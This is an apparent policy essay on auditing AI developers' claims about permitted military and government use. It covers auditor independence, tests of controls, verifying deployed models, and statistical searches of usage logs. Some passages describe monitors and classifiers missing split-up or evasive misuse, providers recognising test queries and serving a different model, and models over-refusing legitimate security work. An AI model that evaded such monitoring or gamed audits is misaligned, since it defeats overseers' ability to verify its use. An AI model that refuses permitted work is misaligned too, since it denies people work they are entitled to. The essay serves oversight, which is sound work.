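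A duty to act only on evidence of a problem is weak if the certifier decides how hard to look for that evidence. According to Schmitt, the evidence was in PIP's own files. An AI auditor who only reads policies and watches a prepared demonstration could miss just as much. The auditor should also examine records that the developer keeps for other reasons, such as cloud bills, support tickets and invoices to integrators. These are harder to falsify consistently, and they could reveal a customer or deployment route that the developer did not disclose.

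The contract should require these checks, and at least one unannounced visit, whether or not the auditor suspects anything. EU law now requires such visits for makers of certain medical devices. A surprise visit to a classified site is harder to arrange because the customer has to let the auditor in. The parties could agree on a few hours' notice and a standing list of auditors' names at the gate.

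### PwC and Facebook's privacy programme

The Facebook case is closer to a permitted-use claim, because an outside party broke Facebook's rules. In 2011, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged Facebook with deceiving users about their privacy. A settlement finalised in 2012 required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have an independent third party assess it every two years for 20 years. Fortune (2019) reports that Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), which concluded in all three of its published reports that the programme was working.

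Meanwhile, a Cambridge University researcher, Aleksandr Kogan, built a personality quiz on Facebook. According to EPIC, a privacy group that sued the FTC to obtain the full assessments, about 270,000 people took the quiz, and the app also collected data on their friends, for a total of up to 87 million people. Kogan broke Facebook's terms for app developers by passing data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The SEC, the US securities regulator, says Cambridge Analytica paid for the data in 2014 and 2015. NYU SEED, a New York University database of securities cases, quotes the SEC as saying Facebook knew about the sale by December 2015.

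| Date | Cambridge Analytica affair | PwC's assessments |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | – | First report: controls effective, with a warning about device makers |
| 2014–2015 | Cambridge Analytica pays Kogan for Facebook data | Second report, for the two years to February 2015: controls effective |
| December 2015 | Facebook knows of the sale by this date | Third period under way |
| 2016–2017 | Facebook tells investors that misuse of data is only a possible risk | Third report, for the two years to February 2017: controls effective |
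| March 2018 | The press reports the affair and the FTC opens an investigation | – |
| July 2019 | Facebook agrees to pay $5 billion to the FTC and $100 million to the SEC | The FTC announces stricter rules for the assessor |

PwC interviewed Facebook's staff and observed its controls. In correspondence that the FTC later released, Facebook (2018) defined the programme as nine assertions supported by 61 controls. One control, which EPIC quotes from the second and third reports, required developers to agree to Facebook's policies before they could access non-public data. An auditor can confirm that developers clicked "agree" without learning whether they followed the policies. An AI developer that requires customers to accept its usage policy has a control with the same weakness.

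The published reports also do not mention that in 2015 Facebook cut off the kind of access that Kogan had used. Other failures came to light in 2019. Chopra (2019), an FTC commissioner who objected to the settlement as too lenient, recounts in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* that Facebook announced in 2014 that apps would lose access to friends' data. It then let existing developers, including Kogan, keep that access for at least another year. It also let apps that spent enough on advertising collect excessive data, while cutting off those that spent less. An AI auditor should therefore compare how a developer handled violations by its biggest and smallest customers.

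PwC did notice one problem with how Facebook gave phone makers access to users' data. The makers went through a certification process, but PwC found little evidence that Facebook checked what they had certified. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019) quotes PwC's warning that a "lack of comprehensive monitoring" made badly implemented privacy settings harder to detect. Facebook responded by replacing the control with one that only required phone makers to agree to its data use policy, and PwC found no exceptions in its next two assessments. The order allowed this because Facebook could choose the standard and change it between assessments.

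Chopra points out that outside monitors often lack independence from the companies that pay them. That may have affected PwC, but an auditor with no financial interest would probably have reached the same conclusion about the new control, because phone makers did agree to the policy. The choice of criteria mattered at least as much as independence. Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, calls such assessments potentially circular, because management asserts that its programme is reasonable and the assessor certifies the programme based on that assertion. She concludes from the redacted reports that the assessors did not map where users' data went or examine known violations. But she says that attestation with sufficiently detailed criteria would look very much like an audit.

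Outsiders cannot tell how much PwC knew, because the FTC blacked out dozens of pages, including test results. The hidden pages may contain more warnings.

Under new rules in the 2019 settlement, the FTC can approve or remove the assessor, who must gather facts and test samples independently instead of relying mainly on management's assertions. According to an FTC fact sheet, the assessor also meets privately with a committee of Facebook's board, and Facebook must send the FTC reports of incidents. MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* reports that the first assessment under these rules ran to 230 pages and found "substantial" shortfalls. We would expect such findings if the new rules had worked, but the order also demanded a more ambitious programme, so Facebook had more requirements it could fail to meet.

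### Comparing the remedies

**Assignment by an outside body** does the most to make an auditor independent, because the developer cannot pick a lenient one. Deciding who should assign auditors is difficult. In Gujarat, neither the researchers nor the regulator owned the factories, but in the United States, any executive agency that assigned auditors to check the Department of War would answer to the same president as the Department. A non-profit body would be more independent, although it could choose only from firms that the government had cleared. In the FTC's milder approach with Facebook, the company proposes an assessor and someone else can reject the choice.

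Under **pooled funding**, developers pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to revenue, and the fund pays the auditors. Pooled funding needs to be combined with assignment, since a developer that still chose its auditor could reward leniency by choosing the same firm again. If the Department contributed to the fund or ran it, auditors would depend on the customer instead of the developer.

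The evidence for **rotation** looks weaker. Gujarat barred audit firms from checking the same plant for more than three years in a row, and false reports were still common. In the United States, three former SEC chairmen testified for compulsory rotation before Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, but Congress did not adopt it. Rotation is also slow when a replacement may need 18 months to get a clearance. A single five-year term that the developer can neither renew nor cut short might work better, because the auditor would not need to please the developer to be reappointed.

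**Disclosure of fees** would cost little and could start immediately. It would be useful for revealing an auditor's other income from the Department, which readers might otherwise never hear about. It would have done less at Facebook, where everyone knew who paid PwC.

**Oversight of auditors** aims to catch bad audits regardless of who pays for them. Sarbanes-Oxley created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that decides which firms may audit listed companies, investigates them and can fine them. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, which could revoke a firm's accreditation and would need final government approval for its standards. Such a body could repeat a sample of each firm's tests, as the back-checks in Gujarat did. For military audits, however, its inspectors would also need clearances, and the government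 would be approving the standards for checking its own conduct.

### Letting developers choose and pay

There is a reasonable case for letting developers choose their own auditors, at least at first. No US law requires audits of permitted-use claims, so a levy or an oversight board would probably have to wait for Congress. A developer can hire an auditor within a month, much as Microsoft itself chose the law firm that reviewed Israeli military use of its cloud. It would also probably share more with a firm it trusts than with one imposed on it. An unwilling developer could technically comply with an access agreement and still take three weeks to answer every request.

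Letting the developer choose the auditor can even help make the auditor independent of the customer. If the government had assigned an auditor to Anthropic during their dispute, few people would have trusted the result. Reputation also gives auditors some reason to be accurate. Duflo and colleagues cite evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge somewhat more even in Gujarat, and they think that markets with a few large firms give auditors better incentives. But they add that recent American experience suggests these incentives are not enough without oversight.

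These arguments justify a quick start but not a permanent arrangement. PIP and Facebook both chose their own assessors. According to Brundage and colleagues, AI developers already have considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information, under contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see. Before work begins, a developer that chooses its auditor should therefore publish the contract, the criteria, the fee and any other income the auditor receives from the developer or the customer. It should pay the fee in full whatever the auditor concludes, and set aside part of the budget for a second firm, chosen by somebody else, to repeat a fifth of the tests.

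## Testing whether the developer's controls work

An auditor can start by testing the developer's own controls, since the developer can open most of them to inspection without asking the customer. The developer's description of these controls is not enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that technical safeguards do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts, and that evidence on how well they work across real uses is limited. It adds that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about these safeguards.

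The table lists the controls in the order they apply to a customer, from application to loss of access. The auditor tests each control's design first and then its operation during the period.

| Control | Aim | Evidence | Test of design | Test of operation | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer screening | Know who the customer is and what it wants the model for | Applications, ownership checks, reasons for acceptance | Would the questions tell a mapping firm from a surveillance contractor? | For a sample of new accounts, compare the date of the check with the date of first use | An account in use before anyone checked it |
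| Contract terms | Bind everyone between developer and user to the same limits | Every contract in the chain | Does each contract repeat the limits? | Follow a sample of end customers back to the developer | An integrator's contract that omits a limit |
| Approval of exceptions | Loosen the rules only for an approved customer and use | Signed exceptions, with reasons and conditions | Does the approver work outside the sales team? | Match every loosened setting to an approval | A loosened setting that nobody approved |
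| Model refusals | Have the model itself decline prohibited requests | A list of what this version should refuse; results of tests before release | Does the list cover the foreseeable misuses? | Send agreed test requests | An answer to a request on the list |
| Classifiers | Block or flag prohibited requests that the model might answer | Settings, thresholds, outage and change logs | Does every route pass through them? | Send test requests; look for gaps in the logs | A gap, or a threshold changed without a reason |
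| Human review | Decide which flags are violations | The queue, reviewers' notes, decisions | Can reviewers see enough to judge purpose? | Repeat the review for a sample of flags | Flags closed in bulk or within seconds |
| Suspension | Stop a customer that broke the rules | Decisions, access logs, appeals | Can the developer cut off this route? | Compare the time of the decision with the last answered request | A suspended customer that still gets answers |

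The rules can change during the audit period. Anthropic's latest policy took effect on 12 November, according to its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), and OpenAI's took effect on 20 November. An auditor covering July to December 2026 would have to judge each item by the version in force on the item's date, even though Anthropic describes most of its changes as clarifications.

### Screening and contracts

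OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid using its services for national security, law enforcement or intelligence purposes without the company's review and approval. OpenAI can enforce this rule only if it knows what a customer is doing. In 2022 it stopped requiring customers to register their applications and switched to automated and manual monitoring. A small defence contractor could therefore open an ordinary account and never mention its client. The auditor can compare the customer list with public records of government contractors and ask whether OpenAI reviewed each match. Some matches will be harmless, such as a contractor that used the model only to schedule staff holidays.

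Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers people who reach Claude through cloud providers, authorised resellers and products that integrate it. But an analyst who uses Claude inside an integrator's tool may never have signed anything with Anthropic. The limits bind the analyst's employer only if each contract in the chain from Anthropic to the employer repeats them, which lawyers call flow-down. The auditor starts with the end customer's contract and works back to the developer's. If the integrator's contract with an agency permits any lawful use and omits the developer's limits, those limits do not bind the agency, however strict the developer's own contract is.

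Companies also need OpenAI's approval to give third parties direct access to its models, but not to build a model into an application. An integrator's platform could fit either category, so the auditor would want to see how OpenAI classified each platform.

### Exceptions for government customers

Anthropic's general policy bars battlefield management, targeting software and tracking people without their consent, so much military work needs an exception. The policy lets Anthropic adjust its limits for "certain governmental customers" if it judges the contract's restrictions and safeguards adequate.

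Published exceptions are a poor guide to what government customers may do. In December 2025, Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* gave only one example, foreign intelligence analysis by carefully selected agencies. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* says this includes work against human trafficking and covert influence campaigns. Anthropic wrote that all its other restrictions remained, including those on domestic surveillance and on designing or using weapons. It also limited exceptions to models at the second level of its safety scale. Yet by January 2026 its military policy also allowed offensive cyber operations. An auditor relying on the public page would have tested Anthropic against rules that did not apply to its military customers. The auditor needs the signed exceptions and should check the safety level of each model delivered under them.

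OpenAI grants exceptions case by case, and they may apply only to the approved partner, use and conditions. An auditor can check whether an exception was used within those limits. OpenAI's *Principles for National Security Partnerships* promises a set process for these decisions and a growing body of precedent, similar to case law. OpenAI plans to share the precedents within the company, so outsiders will probably not see them. An auditor with access could check whether similar requests had received similar answers.

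The *Principles* also affects how an auditor would test OpenAI's red line on autonomous weapons. It does not rule out targeting, but systems that perform critical targeting functions get "heightened scrutiny". It also does not require a human decision on every action a system takes, as long as people make informed decisions about matters such as the type of target, the area and the duration. For each approved targeting use, the auditor should ask what the heightened scrutiny involved and who could have rejected the use.

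Auditors have to trace approvals to settings and settings back to approvals, as with the two lists of deployed models. Starting from the settings reveals more, because an employee who quietly loosened a filter for an important customer would have left no approval form. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) relays a report by The Information that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. If Google cannot refuse such a request, auditors would have no approval decision to test and could only check the record of what changed.

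### Matching the model tested to the model served

Testing the public version of a model may reveal little about the version a government customer receives. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* advertises that these models "refuse less" when handling classified information. OpenAI says it does not give the Department "guardrails off" models, but the Department's version could have guardrails and still differ from the public one. The auditor therefore has to confirm which model, classifiers and standing instructions (the system prompt) the government customer receives.

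The most direct method is to compare files. The developer computes a hash of the model file it delivered, and the customer computes a hash of its own copy. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters any part of the file, so the two should match. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tells auditors to verify that the developer signs model files, keeps them under version control and validates them before deployment. It also tells them to check the developer's inventory of models against its training logs and deployment systems. The same checks should cover classifiers and system prompts, since changing either can change which requests get through.

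A matching hash shows that the customer holds the right file, but proving that this file is answering the customer's requests takes evidence from the hardware. Updates to Claude on its classified route should also leave a paper trail. *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Thiyagu Ramasamy told the court the company could update the model only with the approval of the government and its cloud provider. The dates of those approvals should match the versions on the network.

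An auditor who cannot reach the files can instead send the same requests to the customer's service and to a trusted reference copy, then compare the answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues tested this approach on open models in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). In earlier research, trained classifiers could tell different models apart by their writing about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in the same family about 80% of the time. When Cai and colleagues used such classifiers to distinguish full models from compressed versions of themselves, they were right about half the time, no better than chance. Asking a model to identify itself was no more reliable, because an instruction in the system prompt could make it give another model's name.

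Log probabilities are better evidence. They record the probability the model assigned to each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap test that used them to detect a change as small as one additional step of training. Cai and colleagues found that in March 2025 neither Anthropic's own service nor Amazon's Bedrock gave customers these numbers, but a developer could make them available to its auditor.

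The auditor should repeat the initial comparison at irregular intervals throughout the period, because a provider can alter a model's software or instructions without changing its name. For example, Grok ran with a modified system prompt on the social network X in three separate incidents in 2025. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) treats such drift as a separate problem from swapping one model for another, since the provider may sincerely regard it as the same model throughout. If a later comparison shows a mismatch, the auditor should ask for the change log before making a finding against the developer. As *Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out, outside queries alone cannot distinguish a harmless engineering change from a breach of contract.

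### Test requests through a customer's account

The auditor tests refusals and classifiers by sending requests that should trigger them. This requires written permission, because OpenAI's policies forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and Anthropic's forbid attempts to bypass its guardrails without prior authorisation. An auditor without permission might be suspended.

The auditor writes the requests from the audit criteria, using invented people and data. Some plainly ask for something prohibited, such as a record of a fictional American's movements. Others ask for similar but permitted work, such as a summary of anonymous traffic counts, because otherwise a filter that blocked everything would pass. Before sending each request, the auditor writes down the expected result: a refusal, a block, a flag or an ordinary answer. The prohibited requests don't need to be disguised, because the test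 is whether the control responds to what it was built to catch. Specialists test separately whether a determined attacker could get past it.

The test requests should go through the customer's account, because any exceptions and special settings apply there. Only a few people at the developer should know the timing, and none of them should be staff who review flags. Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest provider could recognise well-known test questions and send those to the genuine model while other users got a cheaper one. A developer could similarly apply its filters more strictly to requests it recognised as tests. Newly written requests, mixed in with the customer's normal work, are harder to recognise. On a classified network, a cleared employee of the customer would have to send the requests while the auditor watched.

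A correct response from one control can hide a fault in another. The model's refusal of a test request doesn't show whether the classifier flagged it. The auditor should also look up each test request in the classifier's log and the review queue.

### One flag from alert to decision

Suppose a city transport agency uses a developer's own service to plan bus routes. Someone there uploads phone-location records and asks which phones visit a particular mosque every Friday and where their owners live. The developer's classifier gives the request a surveillance score of 0.91, above the threshold of 0.80, so it blocks the answer and opens an alert. The auditor checks that the alert contains the full request, the account and the versions of the model and classifier, then reruns the same classifier on the request to see whether it gives the same score.

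A reviewer opens the alert at 9:15 on Wednesday. Anthropic tells its users that a block does not by itself indicate a violation, so the reviewer has to find out whether there was one. She looks at the purpose the agency gave when it applied, any exceptions it has and its earlier requests. The auditor later reads the same material and makes a decision before seeing hers. If the material has too little detail for either of them to judge the purpose, the fault is in the design of the review, and replacing the reviewer would not fix it.

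She asks the agency, which replies that it is studying demand for Friday buses. That explains its interest in the mosque but not in the home addresses. She passes the case to a senior colleague, who suspends the account at 16:40. The auditor then searches the access log for any answer the agency received after that time, including through a second account.

It is harder to test whether a suspension was the right decision. Under its policy, Anthropic "may" warn a customer or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate the customer's access, and OpenAI's wording leaves similar discretion. An auditor cannot fault a developer for choosing a warning unless the developer's internal rules specify when a warning is not enough.

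Some developers may never have cut off a military customer's access. OpenAI says it could terminate its agreement if the Department violated the terms, but does not expect that to happen. The auditor could ask OpenAI to run a drill in which it cuts off a test account that uses the Department's access route and records how long this takes. Such a drill would not have been possible for Claude inside Maven, because Anthropic could not shut down the deployed model.

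### How many items to test

If a developer has granted 12 exceptions, the auditor can read all of them. But the developer may have thousands of flags, in which case the auditor has to decide how large a sample to take and draw it at random.

If staff mishandle a fraction p of all flags, the chance that they handled one randomly chosen flag properly is 1 − p, and the chance that they handled all of n randomly chosen flags properly is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 5%, the chance that they handled every flag properly would be about 60% in a sample of ten and just under 5% in a sample of 59. An auditor who checks 59 randomly chosen flags and finds no failures can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%.

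To get the sample size for any confidence level C, the auditor sets (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 1 − C, where p is now the highest failure rate the criteria tolerate. Taking logarithms gives:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For 95% confidence and a tolerable rate of 5%, the required sample size is −2.996 / −0.0513, or 58.4, which rounds up to 59. For a tolerable rate of 1%, it is −2.996 / −0.01005, or 298.1, which rounds up to 299. The total number of flags hardly matters as long as the sample is a small fraction of it.

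An auditor who finds one bad flag among 59 can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 7.8%, which is too high to support the 5% claim. A plan that allowed for one failure would have needed 93 flags, or 473 for a tolerable rate of 1%. The auditor should choose the plan before drawing the sample and stick to it. If the auditor responded to one failure by checking another 34 flags, and passed the control if those were all clean, a control that failed exactly 5% of the time would pass in about 7.5% of audits instead of 5%.

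The cause of a failure also matters. If a power cut made one review three hours late, staff probably handled the other flags properly. If a reviewer rushed through 400 flags at the end of a Friday and marked them all harmless, the auditor should check the rest of that person's decisions. If the developer claimed that staff reviewed every flag within two working days, one late review makes the claim false as written, however low the overall failure rate.

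To test whether the classifier ran all the time, the auditor should sample from all requests, not just flagged ones, and check that each sampled request has a score. A classifier that is switched off raises no flags, so even a perfect sample of flags will not reveal an outage.

Even if all 299 flags in a sample pass, the auditor has learned only that staff handled nearly all flags properly. The sample excludes harmless-looking requests that never raised a flag. A reviewer can also follow the rules and still be deceived. If the transport agency had told a more plausible lie, such as that it wanted the home addresses to plan a door-to-door service for elderly worshippers, the reviewer might have followed every rule, recorded a sensible reason and restored its access.

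## Searching usage records for prohibited use

To support a claim that nobody used a model for surveillance, the auditor also has to search the requests that no control flagged. For this, the developer or the customer must give the auditor access to its usage records, or logs, which hold every request and answer with the time and the account. Violations may be so rare that an ordinary sample misses them all. Better statistical methods can help find rare violations, but they can't identify a user's purpose if the requests and answers don't show it.

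Suppose the logs for one year hold 100 million requests from 400 customer accounts and, unknown to the auditor, 100 of those requests were for prohibited surveillance. One confirmed case is enough to disprove the developer's claim that no such use occurred, so the auditor first tries to find one.

### Random samples

In this example, one request in a million is prohibited. A sample of 299, which was large enough to test how staff handled flags, would include a prohibited request about 0.03% of the time. If none of the 299 were prohibited, the auditor could be 95% confident only that fewer than 1% of all requests were, so there could still be almost a million violations.

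By the sample-size formula used for flags, the auditor needs to sample about 3 million requests for a 95% chance of including at least one of the 100. At 30 seconds each, reading them would take 25,000 hours, or a year's work for about 12 people. Small samples were enough for staff reviews because the auditor could tolerate some failures, but a single case is enough to disprove a claim that nobody did something.

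### Searching with a classifier

A classifier can check all 100 million requests. Suppose 100 of them are violations, and the classifier catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It returns 90 true flags and about 100,000 false ones, so only about one flag in 1,100 is real. When violations are very rare, even a small error rate on harmless requests produces far more false flags than true ones, which is known as the base-rate problem.

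The classifier still greatly reduces the reading an auditor must do. An auditor who reads the flags in random order needs to read about 3,300 for a 95% chance of finding a real violation, compared with about 3 million requests without the classifier. Reading all 100,090 flags at five minutes each would take one person about four years.

Those error rates are realistic for some subjects. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, which would be 50,000 flags in the example. But ordinary customers ask about people and places far more often than about nerve agents.

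Hacking is a closer comparison, because the same technique can defend a network or attack it. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) describes a detector, built at the AI company Reflection AI, that caught 93.1% of harmful passages when set to flag up to 5% of a deliberately difficult set of harmless sessions. A 5% rate across the example's logs would produce 5 million false flags, although ordinary traffic should be easier to clear. The 93.1% also excludes ambiguous passages, which an auditor would most want to know about. An AI judge labelled the passages by working through a series of policy questions, and it left a passage unlabelled if the possible answers led to different verdicts.

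The mix of harmless requests also affects how many flags are false. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors of AI agents that had followed an attacker's instructions. One detector ranked an attack above a non-attack about 88% of the time, but at a setting meant to catch 80% of attacks, only 7.6% of its flags were right when attacks made up 2% of cases. When attacks made up 0.1% of cases, an estimated 0.4% of its flags were right. It flagged 12% of ordinary harmless cases but 39% of harmless cases that resembled attacks. An intelligence agency's permitted work on foreigners resembles prohibited work on Americans, so its account will probably produce more false flags than most.

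The auditor also has to find out how many violations the classifier misses. Reading the flagged requests cannot show this, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) acknowledges about its own checks of flagged conversations. Sampling the unflagged requests is impractical because the ten remaining violations are spread among almost 100 million. The auditor would need to read about 26 million requests for a 95% chance of including at least one violation.

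A more practical test is to add several hundred invented violations to a copy of the logs and count how many the classifier flags. The auditor should vary the length of these violations as well as their wording, because a surveillance request may include hundreds of pages of records. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that Google DeepMind's detectors did badly on long inputs when trained only on short ones.

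Planted violations measure the catch rate only for the kinds of misuse the auditor thought of. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a partial remedy, developed to find misbehaviour by AI agents. It ranks patterns of behaviour for a person to examine, without using preset categories of misconduct, and measures success by how many items the person has to read before finding a real problem. An auditor could spend part of the budget on a similar search for unusual requests.

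### Adding a second stage

A slower and more accurate model can reread the flags before people do. If it keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, 81 true flags and about 1,000 false ones remain. One in 13 is then real, and a person could read them all in about 90 hours. However, the search now misses 19 violations instead of ten.

AI companies already screen traffic this way, but their first stages pass on a larger share of it. One version of Anthropic's system sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. Kramár and colleagues got their lowest error rate when a stronger model judged the 8% of prompts on which the low-compute detector was least certain, though the margin of error was wide.

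A poor first stage can ruin the whole search, because the second stage receives only what the first one forwards. *Escalate or Close* (2026) measured this with attacks on websites. The stronger model alone caught 99% of one type of attack that had been kept out of its training. When a crude text-matching model chose which 20% of traffic to forward, the combined system caught only 19%. A better first stage raised this to 79%. An auditor examining last year's logs has no customer waiting for an answer, so it makes sense to use more computing and forward more requests.

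### Ranking customers and reading whole sessions

The auditor can also start with the customers most likely to break the rule. Suppose 20 accounts belonging to police forces, intelligence agencies and data brokers make 5% of all requests but 80 of the 100 prohibited ones. The original classifier would correctly flag 72 of those 80, along with about 5,000 permitted requests from the same accounts, so about one flag in 70 would be correct. If the accounts' permitted work looked so much like surveillance that the false-flag rate rose to 1%, about one flag in 700 would be correct.

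The ranking may also be wrong. In this example, 20 violations are in accounts that nobody thought risky, perhaps including one held by a mapping company with an undisclosed government client. The auditor should therefore search the other accounts too, even if less thoroughly.

A classifier can also judge whole sessions instead of single requests. Suppose the 100 million requests form 10 million sessions of ten requests each, and the prohibited requests fall in 20 of those sessions. The classifier might catch 95% of those 20 sessions and wrongly flag 0.1% of the rest. It would return 19 true flags and about 10,000 false ones, so about one flag in 530 would be correct. Each flag takes longer to review, but the reviewer sees what came before and after the suspicious request.

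Context helps most when a user has split a prohibited task into innocent-looking steps. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested this on AI-written transcripts that divided a harmful task into between three and 13 steps. They allowed each monitor to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts. A monitor given only the AI's current message caught 78% of the harmful tasks, and the same model caught 94% when also given the earlier conversation. The 10% setting would be impractical for an auditor because it would flag a million harmless sessions in the example. Pramod and colleagues also caution that good scores on their benchmark don't show whether a monitor can catch users who deliberately try to evade detection.

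Two of their other findings affect audits differently from live monitoring. The monitors often raised a flag before the AI had done anything harmful. This would interrupt legitimate work if the monitor could block it, but an early flag still leads an auditor to the right session. Most of the models tested also flagged between 28% and 48% of transcripts in which the AI immediately refused the harmful request. The audit criteria should specify how to treat these cases. A refused request does not count as using the model for surveillance, but it may show that somebody tried to, so the auditor should check what that account did next.

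### When one account is responsible

All 100 prohibited requests might come from a single office's account. If an auditor picked 59 of the 400 accounts at random and read everything in them, the sample would have about a 15% chance of including the responsible account. For a 95% chance, the auditor would need to read 380 accounts.

Even if all 59 accounts were clean, the auditor could conclude only that fewer than 5% of the accounts, or 20, broke the rule.

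Clustering helps an auditor who searches every account with a classifier. If each account made 250,000 requests, the classifier would return about 250 false flags from each, typically give or take 16. The account responsible for the prohibited use would have about 340 flags, so the auditor could start there. Real accounts differ in size and in the work they do, so the auditor should compare police forces with other police forces, and each account with its own earlier months.

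### What "no violations found" supports

The table shows what people would read under each design and how many of the 100 prohibited requests that material would contain. The last column gives what they could conclude, at 95% confidence, if they read all of it and found no violations. This assumes that they recognise every violation they see.

| Design | What people read | Prohibited requests included | What "no violations found" supports |
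|---|---|---|---|
| Small random sample | 299 requests | Almost certainly none | Fewer than 1 million requests were prohibited. |
| Large random sample | 3 million requests | About 3 | Fewer than about 100 requests were prohibited. |
| Classifier | 100,090 flags | 90 | There was at most one violation of the kinds the classifier is known to catch. Other kinds remain possible. |
| Classifier and second stage | About 1,080 flags | 81 | The same, but a single violation would escape 19% of the time instead of 10%. |
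| Classifier on the 20 riskiest accounts | About 5,070 flags | 72 | The same as for the classifier, but only for those 20 accounts. |
| Classifier on whole sessions | About 10,020 sessions | 95, in 19 sessions | At most one session contained a violation of a known kind, including tasks split within the session. |
| Random sample of accounts | Everything in 59 accounts | All 100 or none, if one account is responsible | Fewer than 20 accounts broke the rule. One could easily have done so. |

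The classifier rows also assume that each violation is caught independently of the others. This may be wrong when one office is responsible for them all. If its staff reuse wording that the classifier doesn't recognise, the classifier could miss all 100 violations, even if it catches 90% on average.

No search of the logs can find requests that were never logged. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes checking the computing that a party declares from looking for computing it has not declared. Searching the logs, however thoroughly, only checks declared use, so the auditor still needs the comparison of delivered models and connected systems to find a hidden route.

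### Inferring purpose from a conversation

The table's assumption that readers recognise violations is the weakest part of the method. The text of a request may not reveal its purpose, as with the aerial photograph of the damaged town.

Several recent studies have measured how well language models sort conversations by purpose. In *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026), two research assistants classified 1,600 opening sessions from an AI platform without seeing a language model's labels, and settled disagreements by discussion or with a third reviewer. The model's labels matched their final classifications 83.9% of the time. Most mismatches involved messages that were brief or ambiguous, or had several purposes.

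Other results are in a similar range. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a classifier correctly sorted 88% of 194 conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan into work, coursework and personal use. A second classifier in the same study, which sorted conversations into asking, doing and expressing, was right only 35% of the time when it chose "expressing". *Signals, Evidence, and Context* found that its labels for the same three categories were right 80% to 85% of the time. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which used nine categories of intent, estimated that people would agree with the model on 72% of conversations.

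These classifiers may be accurate enough to describe how millions of people use a chatbot, but they are far too inaccurate to identify 20 bad sessions in 10 million. A classifier with a 16% error rate would mislabel 1.6 million of those 10 million sessions. The studies also used much easier categories than an auditor needs, and none tested whether a model could distinguish a rescue from a manhunt.

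A more basic problem with using such scores in an audit is that the human judges read the same text as the model, so their agreement does not show that either correctly inferred what the user went on to do. Agreement between several models is even weaker evidence, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* says it cannot replace human checking.

Users' own accounts are not fully reliable either. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared people's descriptions of their AI use with chat histories they had donated. Of the supporting roles, such as helping them deliberate, that people named among their top three uses, 40% were among the bottom three in their histories. After seeing an analysis of their own histories, 92% agreed it was accurate. Even honest staff may misremember, so an auditor who interviews a customer's staff should show them the relevant sessions first.

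A purpose stated in a request can lead a model to mistake legitimate use for prohibited use, or the reverse. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 prompts from students defending computer networks in an American competition. Every prompt was legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. They refused 21.8% of the prompts that mentioned the user's authority or the competition, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed those statements from the same tasks, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The models may have treated a claim of authority as a trick, which it sometimes is. Newer models may judge better, but they still cannot check the claim from the text alone, whereas an auditor can compare it with the customer's record of approved uses.

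Some test sets try to separate purpose from subject. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) presents the same task in harmless, ambiguous and malicious versions. An auditor could write similar sets about surveillance to check that a classifier responds to the purpose and not just to words such as "location". But a user hiding a malicious purpose would send the ambiguous version. OpenAI's researchers sorted prompts into the same three groups in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), and they concede that intent "can be relatively subjective", giving a request to exploit a software flaw as an example.

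### Which prohibitions leave traces in the logs

A user can also divide a task so that no single log contains all of it. An analyst might translate messages with one company's model, extract the names with another's, and match them to addresses in an ordinary database. Each model's log would show routine office work. An auditor cannot reconstruct the task by searching whole sessions, because the decisive step happened in the database.

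An auditor can learn more from the logs about some prohibited uses than others. The table starts with uses that may be visible in a single request and ends with those that depend on what happens elsewhere in the customer's systems.

| Prohibited use | What the logs may show | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a social-credit scheme | A request for scoring rules | Whether the scheme was for real use, research or a training exercise |
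| Tracking a named American | The name and a request for the person's movements | Whether the person is American, or falls under an exception such as staff or patients |
| Scoring a population one person at a time | Thousands of nearly identical requests about different people | What the customer did with the scores |
| Analysing personal data bought in bulk | The format and quantity of the records | Who supplied them, and whether the people in them consented |
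| Making high-stakes decisions without human approval | The model's recommendation | Whether an official reviewed it |
| Directing an autonomous weapon | An image, and an answer giving a vehicle's position | Whether a program acted on the answer before any person did |

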